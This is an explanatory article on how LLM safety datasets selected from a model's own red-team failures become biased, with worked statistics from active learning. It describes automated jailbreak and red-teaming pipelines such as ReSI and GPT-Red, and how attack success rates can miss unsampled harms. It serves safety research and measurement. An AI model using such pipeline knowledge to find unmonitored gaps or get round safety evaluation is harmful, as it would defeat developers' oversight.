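# Sampling bias when a model's own failures select its safety data

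## How a model's own failures become its safety data

Safety data for a large language model consist of prompts, often with responses attached, that developers use to train the model away from harmful behaviour or to check how it behaves. Many developers choose these prompts by testing the model and collecting the ones on which it fails, rather than by sampling user requests at random. The testing is usually red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses.

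A pipeline of this kind forms a loop, because the target model (the model being tested and then trained) affects which data it is trained on. A prompt is included only if the model handled it badly, so the data differ from the deployment distribution, the mix of requests the model will meet in real use. A systematic difference between selected data and the distribution they are meant to represent is called sampling bias. Nobody knows the deployment distribution exactly, so developers approximate it with logs of past traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists several things that can make old logs a poor guide, including new tools, world events and seasonal changes in what people ask.

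### One round, step by step

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, a recursive safety improvement (ReSI) pipeline. The team ran it on four language models from the Qwen, Ministral, DeepSeek and Safin families.

A round begins with a fixed pool of candidate prompts. Zheng and colleagues take theirs from the training part of WildJailbreak, a public collection of adversarial prompts that use role-play, hypothetical framing or similar devices to get a request past a model's refusals. They hold back 128 requests for later checks and use three automated red-team methods to turn the rest into new attack prompts, in some cases adjusting the prompts to the target model's replies.

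The target model answers each attack prompt, and a judge, either a person or a model, decides whether the answer counts as a failure. In ReSI the judge is GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It scores every response from 1, for a refusal or a change of subject, to 5, for carrying out the forbidden request in full. Only a 5 counts as a failure. A response that contains explicitly prohibited content but stops short of what the user wanted gets a 4, so it never enters the attack data.

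A judge's reliability depends on its true positive rate, the share of harmful responses it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless responses it flags by mistake. False positives matter a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the harmful responses and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so more than half of the "failures" passed to the next step are mistakes. A strict cut-off like ReSI's generally reduces such mistakes but misses more real failures.

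Each prompt then gets a score. ReSI's score records only whether the attack drew a 5. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, use a finer measure. A language model chooses its words partly by chance and may refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time, so they sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 WildJailbreak prompts and had three judge models vote on every response. A prompt's harmful rate is the share of its responses that the majority found harmful. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, as the target, 2,607 prompts never produced a harmful response, 5 produced one every time, and the other 2,388 produced one some of the time. A record of which prompts the target model fails on, and how often, is the model's failure profile.

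A selection rule turns the profile into a dataset. In their main experiment, Gupta and colleagues sort the 2,388 in-between prompts by harmful rate and train on the upper half. ReSI removes duplicates and keeps the successful attacks. A prompt's selection probability is the chance that the rule picks it at a given step. An attack that ReSI's target model resisted has zero chance of entering the attack data.

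In ReSI, Zheng and colleagues first pair each source of attacks with each of several training methods, and by default give every pairing a short training run on 512 successful attacks. Some methods fine-tune the model on written examples, and another uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good responses. The two pairings that improve safety the most then go on to full-scale training, each using all the successful attacks from its source.

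Then the testing starts again. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of red-team goals that led to a response the judge classed as harmful. A new candidate has to lower this rate on the 128 reserved requests or, for models that already resist nearly all of those, on 50 harder ones. Because a model could get a perfect attack success rate by refusing everything, the candidate also has to avoid over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, especially ones that resemble harmful ones. ReSI therefore rejects any candidate that does more than three percentage points worse than the original model at answering 50 harmless prompts in full, or at following instructions in another 50. The best remaining candidate becomes the target model of the next round. The loop ends when no candidate passes, and the four models completed between one and three rounds each.

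The results look strong. On 2,000 WildJailbreak test prompts, the attack success rate fell from 11.05% to 0.45% for the Qwen model and from 85.15% to 2.60% for Ministral. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack method not used in training, succeeded against the four models 86.01% of the time on average before ReSI and 31.45% afterwards. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other figures deserve less weight, because the prompts they used to choose between candidates overlap with the final tests of over-refusal, instruction following and one further attack method. GPT-4o also judged both the training data and the final attacks, so any kind of harm it fails to detect would be missing from both. All the safety tests are attacks, so they don't measure how often these models misbehave when nobody is attacking them.

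Two years earlier, Diao, Li and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of a similar loop in *SEAS*. One language model wrote the attack prompts, a classifier judged the responses, and both the attacker and the target model trained on the results.

### How the target model gets into the data

The target model can influence its data in three ways, and a single pipeline may use them all.

Developers can use a model's failures to rank existing prompts, as Gupta and colleagues did. The pool of prompts doesn't change, so anyone who has it can compare the selected half with the rest and see what the selection favoured. If the pool lacks a kind of harm, the selected data will lack it too, however the prompts are ranked.

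Developers can also use the failures to train a generator, a model that writes new prompts. In SEAS, the red-team model writes several prompts from the same starting material, and training then pushes it towards those that drew a harmful response and away from those that did not. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea at OpenAI on a far larger scale. It rewards an attacker model for each valid failure it causes, and rewards the defending models, which train at the same time, for resisting the attack and completing their intended task. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its forerunners to train every production model since GPT-5.2, and also uses GPT-Red in evaluation. With a generator, there is no fixed list of prompts to compare the selection against. The prompts it could have written but did not are never recorded, and the kinds of prompts it tends to write change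 as the target model changes.

Finally, the target model can train on its own responses. For each prompt in their training set, Gupta and colleagues pick one of the safe responses at random and fine-tune the model to give it. Diao and colleagues pair a safe response with a harmful response to the same prompt and train the target model to prefer the safe one. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) extends this to agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. When an attempt fails, the same model receives the task, the failed attempt and the feedback on it, and proposes several repairs. Automatic checks score each repair for security, usefulness, over-refusal and valid use of tools, and the model trains only on repairs that pass. The checks are necessary because some of the raw repairs are unsafe, incomplete, invalid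 or plain refusals.

Using the model's own answers spares developers the cost of expert-written ones, but prompts that the model never answers safely provide nothing to imitate. Gupta and colleagues had to drop the five prompts on which the model failed every time, which were the hardest by their own measure. Losing five prompts out of 5,000 hardly matters, but the loss could be considerable with a target model that fails much more often.

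ReSI combines these approaches. Its data include WildJailbreak prompts that worked without changes, as well as prompts from generators. During reinforcement learning, the target model writes eight responses to each prompt, and ReSI keeps the prompt only if some responses earn the reward and others do not.

### The comparison with active learning

Much of the theory about data that a model selects for itself comes from the field of active learning, in which the model's current state determines which examples someone labels next. For example, a photo app might sort 10,000 photos by the people in them. The app sorts most of the library by itself and prompts the owner to name only the few dozen faces it is least certain about. Each answer improves the sorting and changes which faces the app asks about next. This saves a great deal of labelling, but the labelled photos are mostly hard cases, such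 as sisters who look alike, people in sunglasses and faces in bad light, so they don't show what a typical photo in the library looks like.

The comparison holds on the main point, because the current model also determines which prompts go into a safety pipeline's next round of training, and the selection changes as the model does. The selected prompts represent ordinary requests poorly for the same reason that the labelled photos represent the library poorly.

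The comparison with the photo app has limits. The app selects photos by uncertainty, while the safety pipeline selects prompts by failure, and a model that responds harmfully to the same prompt 64 times out of 64 shows no uncertainty. (Rules that require a mixture of safe and harmful responses, like the one in ReSI's reinforcement-learning stage, are closer to the app's method.) The app also picks a face before anyone has named it, whereas Gupta and colleagues pick a prompt after the judges have labelled its responses, so the judges' mistakes affect which prompts are selected. And the app can only choose from existing photos, while a generator makes up new prompts. Gupta and colleagues point to a closer match for their method, hard-example mining, a computer-vision technique that concentrates training on the images a model currently gets wrong. A result from active learning may well carry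 over to safety data, but it needs to be tested there first.

### Why developers select failures

Safety training has made harmful responses rare, which is good for users and inconvenient for anyone who needs examples of them. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. If a prompt has a probability ρ of producing a harmful response on each try, the probability of seeing at least one in N independent tries is

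1 − (1 − ρ)^N.

If ρ is 1%, a single try has a 1% chance of showing the fault, and 64 tries have a 47% chance of showing it at least once. The same team tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 100 prompts from each of four safety benchmarks, and the attack success rate rose on all four as they sampled more responses.

The formula also applies to random samples of user requests. OpenAI calculated that a type of misbehaviour must occur at a rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. At that rate, a developer who judged 100,000 responses could expect to find about three examples to train on. By contrast, nearly half of the 5,000 adversarial prompts that Gupta and colleagues tried produced at least one harmful response.

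Labels cost money as well. Diao and colleagues cite the expense and slowness of manual red teaming as a reason to automate it, and Hajra and colleagues observe that when people have to review the responses, a small, varied set is far more practical than a large, repetitive one. Automated judges have made each label cheaper, but the total expense can still be large. Sampling 64 responses to each of 5,000 prompts produces 320,000 responses for one target model, and having three judges label each response requires 960,000 verdicts. Most responses from a well-trained model are also near-copies of the same refusal, and Hajra and colleagues argue that further training on these gains little. A developer with a fixed budget therefore gets more safety training from the failures.

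### Finding faults and counting them

A set of prompts can be good for finding faults but bad for estimating how common they are. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 10,000 typical requests, and assume for simplicity that each request either always fails or never does. The failure rate is 1%, but the developer keeps only the 100 failures, and the failure rate on that set is 100%. After training, the model fails on 20 of the 100, which is clear progress on known faults. If nothing else has changed, the failure rate on typical requests is now 0.2%. If the training has caused new failures among the 9,900 discarded requests, the rate is higher, and the 100 selected prompts can't show how much higher.

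OpenAI based one of the main benchmarks in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, on cases in which its existing models did not yet respond ideally. It warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." Selecting data this way also makes it harder to compare models. For another test in the card, GPT-Red and other attacker models wrote prompts to break earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refuse these prompts less often than Astra does, which OpenAI says is expected. Some of Astra's lead presumably comes from better training, and some may exist because the attackers had tested their attacks on its predecessors.

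Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that prompts on which earlier models had failed were little better than chance at predicting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release, even among types whose rates changed markedly. Representative samples, however, can miss rare failures. OpenAI points out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million. The only practical way to find such a failure before a user does is to search for it deliberately.

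## Why the selected data stop representing real use

To know how safe a model is in use, a developer needs to know how often it fails on the requests people actually send. Statisticians call this quantity the population risk. Let p(x) be the share of request x in the deployment distribution, and L(x) the probability that the model's response to x is a failure. The population risk is

r = Σ p(x) L(x),

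where the sum runs over every possible request. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, define it more generally, so that L can be any measure of error.

Nobody can test every request, so developers test some of them and take the plain average of the results. If they draw the requests at random from the deployment distribution, the average is too high in some samples and too low in others, but it has no systematic error. A selection rule draws request x with some other probability, q(x). The plain average then has an expected value of Σ q(x) L(x), and its expected error is

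bias = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] L(x).

Sampling bias is the difference between q and p, and this sum is its effect on the measured failure rate. The effect is zero if the model fails equally often on every prompt, because q and p each add up to 1 and their differences cancel. It is also zero if the selection rule favours prompts for reasons unrelated to failure. In a safety pipeline, however, q depends on the model and is usually high where L is high. The pipeline then oversamples prompts on which the model often fails, so the sum is positive and the measured risk is too high.

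### A pool of 1,000 prompts

Suppose a pool of 1,000 prompts matches real use exactly. The model fails 1% of the time on each of 900 easy prompts and 40% of the time on each of 100 hard ones. If it answers every prompt once, the developer can expect 9 failures from the easy prompts and 40 from the hard ones, so the true failure rate is 49 in 1,000, or 4.9%.

Now suppose a selector has learned where the failures are and spends 80% of its draws on the hard prompts. The expected failure rate among its draws is

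0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 1% = 32.2%,

more than six times the true rate. Every label may be correct, and the model really does fail 40% of the time on the hard prompts. Only the mix is wrong.

More testing only makes the developer more certain of the wrong number. With 100 draws, the measured rate will usually fall between 23% and 41%, and with 10,000 draws it will usually fall between 31% and 33%.

Dividing by six or seven doesn't help either, because the size of the error changes with the model. Suppose further training lowers the failure rate on the hard prompts from 40% to 20% but raises it on the easy ones from 1% to 3%. The rate measured with the same selector falls to 16.6%, which looks like a halving of the risk, but the true rate has only fallen from 4.9% to 4.7%.

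All of this is arithmetic and applies to safety data as much as to any other kind, but the size of the bias depends on the data. Farquhar and colleagues measured it by holding a model fixed, choosing test points with an active-learning rule, and comparing the plain average loss on those points with the true risk. The average was too high for a simple regression on artificial data and for a neural network classifying handwritten digits, because the rule had picked the hardest points. The bias was small for the same kind of network on pictures of clothing. They also checked the 15 most-cited papers that followed up an influential 2017 method for active learning on images, and found that only two mentioned the bias and neither addressed it.

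Real pools, such as WildJailbreak, add a second error, because they don't match real use to begin with. If u(x) is the share of prompt x in the pool, the total difference splits into two parts:

q(x) − p(x) = [q(x) − u(x)] + [u(x) − p(x)].

The pool itself is enough to measure the first bracket, but measuring the second takes information about what users ask.

### A group the learner never visits

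An estimate that is too high at least errs on the side of caution, but selection can also hide failures. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives the standard illustration.

Their data points lie along a line in four separate groups. Call them A, B, C and D, from left to right. A and D hold 45% of the data each, and B and C hold 5% each. Every point has a hidden label, plus or minus, which the learning algorithm can pay to see:

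| Group | Share of the data | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | all minus |
| B | 5% | all plus |
| C | 5% | left half minus, right half plus |
| D | 45% | all plus |

The learner has to classify the points with a single cut, labeling everything to its left minus and everything to its right plus. No cut gets every point right. The best one lies between A and B and misclassifies only the minus points in the left half of C, which make up 2.5% of the data.

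The learner begins with the labels of a few random points. Since A and D hold 90% of the data, five random points have a 59% chance of all coming from those two groups. In that case the learner has only minuses from the far left and pluses from the far right, and it places its first cut near the middle, inside C. From then on it always selects the point nearest the cut for labeling. A minus moves the cut to the right and a plus moves it to the left, until the cut settles in the middle of C, where the labels change.

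The learner never requests labels in B. It has found minus points in C, and under the single-cut rule everything to the left of a minus must also be minus. The final cut therefore misclassifies all of B, an error of 5%, which is twice the best achievable. Extra labels don't change this, because the learner requests all of them in C. Dasgupta and Langford note in *A tutorial on active learning* that the problem remains "even with infinitely many labels". The method is not statistically consistent, meaning that it does not approach the best available classifier as the number of labels grows.

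The plain average now underestimates the error. The final cut classifies every labelled point correctly, so the measured error is 0%, while the true error is 5%. In the formula for the bias, q is zero in the one group where the classifier is always wrong.

If a single cut can separate the labels perfectly, asking about points near the cut amounts to a binary search. Dasgupta calculates in *Two faces of active learning* that this strategy needs about 20 labels where random sampling needs a million. But some early active-learning algorithms are inconsistent when no cut fits perfectly, as Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009) note in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*. They prove that weighting the selected points can restore consistency, provided every point's selection probability stays safely above zero.

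Dasgupta traces the failure to the learner's reliance on its single best guess. A more careful algorithm keeps every cut still plausible given the labels so far. After the first few random points, these include all the cuts between A and D. Some of them put B on the plus side and others on the minus side, so the algorithm can rule some out by querying B.

Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse when the data have more than one dimension, because a small group can then go unnoticed in many more places. Requests to a language model vary in topic, language, tone, length and much else, so the warning seems relevant to safety data, but the example is a thought experiment about a simple classifier. A comparable case might be a model that gives dangerous answers to plainly worded questions about mixing medicines. If the pool contains only elaborate role-play attacks, and the generator learns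 to write more of those, the pipeline never records a failure on the medical questions. The attack success rate can fall almost to zero while the model keeps giving the same dangerous answers.

### Over-sampled, under-sampled and never sampled

The ratio p(x)/q(x) compares how common a request is in real use, p(x), with how often the selection rule draws it, q(x). *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) uses the largest value of this ratio to measure how far the training data differ from the data a model will later receive.

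In the pool of 1,000, the hard prompts make up 10% of real use and 80% of the draws, a ratio of 0.125. This over-sampling inflates the plain average and uses up the budget, but it gives the developer plenty of evidence about the hard prompts. Anyone who knows the ratio can give each of these results less weight.

Easy prompts make up 90% of real use but only 20% of the draws, so they are under-sampled by a factor of 4.5. The main problem is that the estimate of their failure rate is noisy. Out of 100 draws, about 20 are easy prompts, and there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 produces a failure. The developer would then estimate the failure rate on easy prompts as zero, although they account for 9 of every 49 failures in real use. If one of the 20 does produce a failure, the estimate is 5%, five times the true rate. More draws would fix this, because the selector sometimes picks easy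 prompts.

When q is zero, the ratio has no finite value, and more draws don't help. Farquhar and colleagues show that even with ideal corrective weights, the expected estimate equals the true risk minus the ignored prompts' contribution to it. The corrected estimate would be 4.0% instead of 4.9% if the rule never drew the 900 easy prompts, and 0.9% if it never drew the 100 hard ones. Omitting the smaller group therefore causes a much larger error. The developer can't tell from the collected data which of the two has happened, because that depends on failures among prompts that were never drawn.

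A strict cut-off like ReSI's gives some prompts a selection probability of zero, and so does leaving them out of the pool. A rule based on uncertainty can do the same. *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle* (2016) analyses a rule that selects each item with a probability proportional to 1 minus the algorithm's confidence in its own prediction. Once that confidence reaches 1, the rule never selects the item, even if the prediction is wrong.

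Selection can also become very uneven without excluding any data. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) describes a simulation in which a classifier selected data points for labelling according to how much the labels would help with a later decision. Over 1,000 repetitions, this method concentrated its selections in small regions and strongly favoured one class of data, while random sampling chose each data point about equally often.

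### The Bayesian reply

According to Farquhar and colleagues, David MacKay considered this bias in an early paper on active learning and dismissed it on the basis of the likelihood principle. The thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) states the principle as follows: given a statistical model, the likelihood (the probability that the model assigns to the observed data) is a complete summary of the evidence, "regardless of how the data was acquired."

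The mathematics behind this is short. A Bayesian starts with a prior probability for each possible setting θ of the model's parameters and updates it with the data. If a selection rule chose each input x after looking at the earlier results, then

P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(y | x, θ) × Π q(x | earlier data),

where y is the label of x and Π means multiplying over all the data points. The last factor doesn't contain θ, because the rule looked only at the earlier data and never at the true parameters. It therefore multiplies the probability of every θ by the same number, and it cancels when the Bayesian rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

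The argument works for the pool of 1,000. Selection changes how often the model gets a hard prompt, but not how often it fails on one. An analyst who estimates a separate failure rate for each group will get about 40% for hard prompts and 1% for the rest, however the selector divides its draws. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the pool, 10% and 90%, gives the correct overall rate of 4.9%.

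*What You Don't Know Won't Hurt You* (2026) applies the same reasoning to catalogues of events from which researchers choose some for follow-up observation, and extends it to active learning. The selection terms cancel as long as the analysis includes all the data that went into the decisions. A safety pipeline that keeps only the failures breaks this condition. In 10,000 draws from the pool, the expected result is 3,200 failures in 8,000 draws from the hard prompts and 20 failures in 2,000 draws from the easy ones. If the developer throws away the successes, every remaining result in both groups is a failure, and the developer can't recover the 40% or 1% failure rate. The developer needs to keep at least a count of the safe responses.

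The more serious objection is that the argument holds only if the model is well specified, meaning that it matches the true relationship under some setting of its parameters. An analyst who assumes that all 1,000 prompts share a single failure rate is using a misspecified model and will conclude from the same draws that the rate is about 32.2%. Following the likelihood principle does not prevent this error.

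*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple example to show that unrepresentative data can badly harm a misspecified model without harming a well-specified one. The truth is y = x² plus some noise. One analyst fits a curve of the form y = βx², which is well specified, and another fits a straight line, y = βx, which is not. If there is no noise and both analysts see only the points at x = 1 and x = 2, the first finds β = 1 and correctly predicts that y is 100 at x = 10, while the second finds β = 1.8 and predicts 18. If the second analyst had seen all ten whole-number points from 1 to 10, the line would still be wrong, but its average squared error over those points would be about a tenth as large.

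Sloman and colleagues simulated Bayesian adaptive design, a form of active learning that chooses each data point for the information it is expected to provide. They found that the bias grew as the model became more misspecified, and that models assuming noisier observations were less affected. The same pattern appeared in a simulated experiment on people's preferences, where the relationships were nonlinear.

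Tang and colleagues explain why active learning is especially exposed. It relies on the model twice, once to choose the data and again to learn from them, so a wrong assumption can do damage at both stages. They also prove a limit on the resulting error. In simplified form, with high probability,

error ≤ C × (B² + K/n + A).

C is the largest value of p(x)/q(x), B is the largest gap between the truth and the best model available, and K/n is a term that shrinks as the number of data points n grows. A is the interaction between the model's built-in error and the error from limited data, and it can raise or lower the total. If the model is well specified, A and B are zero, so enough data will reduce the error to zero even if the sampling is quite uneven. MacKay assumes this case. If the model is misspecified, B² remains however much data the analyst collects, and C multiplies it. The proof also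 requires every input to have some chance of selection, or C would be infinite.

Misspecification also causes the failure in Dasgupta and Hsu's example. The learner treats group B's labels as certain only because it assumes that the labels change once along the line, when they change three times. A model that allowed for several changes would have left B's labels uncertain.

In *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, MacKay (1992) proposes three criteria for choosing data. He acknowledges in the abstract that all three depend on having the right set of hypotheses, which "may prove to be their main weakness."

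For safety data, the weakness looks decisive, at least where the aim is to measure a failure rate. (Training is a separate matter, because the bias sometimes helps there.) The Bayesian argument can't justify a plain average, because a plain average contains no model of which requests fail. To rely on the argument, a developer would need a model that predicts the failure rate for every kind of request, including kinds that the selector avoids, and real requests don't come sorted into an easy group and a hard one. Suppose that 20 of the 900 easy prompts are in a language the selector never draws, and that the model fails on 40% of those and about 0.1% of the other 880. The true rate is still 4.9%. An analyst who uses separate rates for easy and hard prompts was right before but now gets 4.1%, because the estimate misses failures in that language.

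## The first round: failures the starting model does not show

Before the first round, a selection rule has few or no failures to draw on, so it has little information about where to sample. Researchers call this stage a cold start, a term from recommender systems, where a new customer has no purchase history to base recommendations on.

An active-learning project often begins with a small set of labelled examples, called a seed set. Developers train a first model on the seed set and use it to score the remaining unlabelled examples. With so few labels, the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are unreliable. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) warns that the seed set may also contain too many examples of some classes, which can bias later rounds.

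A safety pipeline starts with a target model that can already hold a conversation and a judge that can label its responses, but it lacks known failures. The pool of prompts and the generator's starting material are the seeds, and the score is a count of failures in a limited number of responses. A type of harm missing from the seeds will probably be missing from the second round too, because the generator gets no reward for writing prompts that target it.

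### The cost of the first example

Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) use a simple problem in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* to show how much the first example matters. Points on a line from 0 to 1 are positive inside an unknown interval and negative elsewhere. A learner can ask for the label of any point and must locate the interval closely enough to misclassify at most a fraction ε of the line.

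A learner that knows no positive point needs on the order of 1/ε queries. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the interval is slightly wider than that. The learner can't ignore the interval, because calling every point negative would exceed the allowed error. But each negative answer only shows that the interval doesn't contain that point, so the learner has to try about 1,000 evenly spaced points to be sure of hitting it.

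Once the learner has one positive point, it can find each end of the interval by binary search, halving the remaining range with every query. That takes about 10 queries for each end, or 20 in all. In general, the number of queries is on the order of log(1/ε).

This implies that a clever selection rule is little better than random sampling for finding a rare harm with no known example. If one request in 10,000 leads to the harm, a developer who samples at random will need 10,000 labels on average to find the first case. Adaptive selection needs few labels only after the developer has found that case.

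An example of one harm may not help the learner find another. If the positive points form several separate intervals, the learner needs an example from each. A pipeline that starts with examples of hate speech could become very good at finding more hate speech and still have no example of financial fraud to start from.

Beygelzimer and colleagues propose asking people to search for examples. Someone building a hate-speech filter can find hate speech on the web in minutes, while a random batch of text will probably contain none. Human red-teamers can do the same for a safety pipeline, though only for harms they have thought of. The proof is about points on a line, and harmful prompts may not form neat blocks, so the exact improvement may not carry over. A language model has an advantage over the learner in the proof because it can write or recognise examples from a description.

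### Failures that a finite sample misses

A prompt can be in the pool and still not show its failure. By the formula for repeated tries, a prompt with a failure rate of ρ shows no failure in N responses with probability (1 − ρ)^N. With 64 responses per prompt, the number that Gupta and colleagues used, the results are as follows:

| Failure rate of the prompt | Chance of no failure in 64 responses | Responses needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
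|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | about 60 |
| 1% | 53% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 94% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.4% | about 30,000 |

A filter that keeps only prompts with observed failures discards those that happened to show none. Out of 1,000 prompts that each fail 1% of the time, it drops about 526, although these are as dangerous as the ones it keeps. Out of 1,000 that each fail 0.1% of the time, it drops about 938.

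Gupta and colleagues left out 2,607 prompts that never failed in 64 responses each. Of the 1,194 easiest prompts they kept, 39% (about 466) had failed exactly once. A standard way to estimate the average failure rate of the discarded prompts is to divide 466 by 64, and then by 2,607. This gives about 0.3%, provided the judges' labels are correct.

For a single prompt, the uncertainty is much larger. One way to estimate it is the "rule of three", which *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) mentions among several methods for this problem. If an event hasn't occurred in n independent trials, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A prompt with no failures in 64 responses could therefore have a failure rate of up to about 4.7%.

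Small failure rates matter when a model handles many requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They found that many queries have a small chance of producing harmful output, including attacks that the model refuses nearly every time. A prompt with a 0.1% failure rate will produce about 100 harmful responses if users send it 100,000 times.

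Drawing more responses soon takes a lot of compute. At 3,000 responses per prompt, a pool of 5,000 prompts requires 15 million. Jones and colleagues avoid much of this computation by calculating the probability of a particular harmful output directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries in a small set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, still sample responses but repeatedly shift compute towards partly written ones that seem more likely to end in the rare event. Either method could help to rank prompts that have shown no failures, but the developer has to specify the failure in advance.

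### Early experiments on text and images

The main experiments on cold start are several years old and use classifiers. In *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling*, Yuan, Lin and Boyd-Graber (2020) tested BERT, an early language model, on one set of news articles, two sets of reviews, and one set of medical abstracts from PubMed. They added 100 labelled sentences in each of ten rounds and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

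One of the six selection methods picked the sentences on which the classifier was most uncertain. On PubMed, where some classes are much rarer than others, this method had the lowest accuracy because the uncertainty scores carried little information in the early rounds. Yuan and colleagues' own method picked sentences containing words to which the pre-trained BERT assigned low probability, and spread its choices across clusters of these sentences, without using the classifier's scores. It did best overall, especially in the early rounds, but the differences between methods shrank as labels accumulated.

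The first choice can be even worse for images. In *Making Your First Choice*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2022) compared six active-learning methods with random selection on three sets of medical images and one of everyday objects. In the medical set with nine types of colorectal tissue, a random selection of 26 images covered 95% of the types on average, while the uncertainty-based method covered only three and another method only one. Even with 40,498 images, 45% of the training set, most of the methods strongly favoured some types of tissue.

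Chen and colleagues also tested whether a bad start affects later rounds. They chose the first 20 images in nine different ways, then added 10 per round until they had 50. The model's score at 20 images correlated strongly with its score at 50, with coefficients from 0.67 to 0.92 depending on how they selected the later images. Some correlation is expected because the final 50 images include the first 20, and three rounds leave little time to recover. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that the effect on average accuracy can fade. However, this offers little reassurance about safety, because average accuracy can recover while the model still gets a rare class wrong.

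Newer language models may be less sensitive to how the first example is chosen. In *ALLabel* (2025), a large language model picked out named items in text, guided by a few labelled examples. Choosing the first example deliberately instead of at random improved the score by only 0.4 to 0.9 points on three datasets, roughly as much as the scores varied from one random start to another.

### Typical examples or difficult ones

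Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) argue in *Active Learning on a Budget* that a better uncertainty score won't fix cold start, because difficult examples are the wrong ones to label first. They found that typical examples work better when the budget is small, and uncertain ones when it is large.

Their theory divides the data into an easy region and a hard region. In one example, the easy region holds 80% of the data, and an example from the hard region is worth only a tenth as much to the learner. With m₁ easy examples and m₂ hard ones, the error is

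0.8 × e^(−m₁) + 0.2 × e^(−0.1 m₂).

At the start, adding easy examples reduces the error 40 times as fast as adding hard ones. After eight easy examples and two hard ones, little error remains in the easy region, and adding hard examples reduces the error about 61 times as fast as adding easy ones. If the learner samples the regions in proportion to their size, the best choice switches from easy to hard examples at about five examples. Real tasks need far more data, and Hacohen and colleagues say a "small" budget may still mean many examples when the task is complex.

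They tested the idea on standard image collections, adding one to ten labels per class in each round. Their method, TypiClust, sorts the pool into clusters and selects an image from the densest part of each. It clearly beat random selection, while seven established methods only matched random selection or did worse. With many labels, TypiClust fell behind.

Hacohen and colleagues tested whether unreliable uncertainty scores were to blame. They trained a separate network on all the labels in one collection and used its much more reliable scores to choose images for a new network. With a small budget, choosing the most uncertain images this way worked even worse than the ordinary uncertainty methods. A follow-up, *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023), describes a procedure that compares both kinds of strategy with random selection to decide which suits a given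 budget.

Tests on language models don't show the same simple switch. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, trained three models with reinforcement learning on 10% of the available problems. The hardest problems, those the starting model failed most often, gave the largest gains for every model on both tasks. On school mathematics, they raised accuracy by 34 to 39 percentage points, compared with 29 to 36 for random problems and 3 to 15 for the easiest. The other task, tracking shuffled objects, had only 125 training problems, so 10% was about a dozen.

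A likely reason is that these models already knew a good deal about the tasks, unlike a classifier trained from scratch. The training method also matters. The model learns by comparing good and bad attempts at the same problem, and on an easy problem it soon makes only good attempts, leaving no bad ones to compare them with.

Zhang and Gross (2026), in *PPL-Factory*, fine-tuned language models on written examples instead, and measured difficulty by how improbable each example was to the model. They select easier examples when the data budget is large and examples of middling difficulty when it is smaller. For very small budgets, they draw at random from the middle range to avoid a narrow, biased set. Training on 10% of the data, selected this way, beat training on the full set by 0.9 points on one mathematics benchmark and 4.8 on another.

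So the low-budget result from images does not always hold for language models, and none of these experiments used safety data. A developer with no known failures still has good reason to include some plain, typical requests for each type of harm in the first round, because they improve coverage. It is not yet known whether they also make better training data than difficult attacks at that stage.

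### Cold start in moderation systems

OpenAI faced the problem with real traffic when it built a classifier to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. At the lower rate, random sampling yields about one example per 5,900 prompts.

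The team began with public datasets and synthetic text. For categories with hardly any public data, they wrote templates that told GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, what kind of text to produce, and randomly filled in details such as the narrator and style. People then labelled the results. The first classifier then scored a large random sample of real traffic, and the team selected text from it for labelling, some at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

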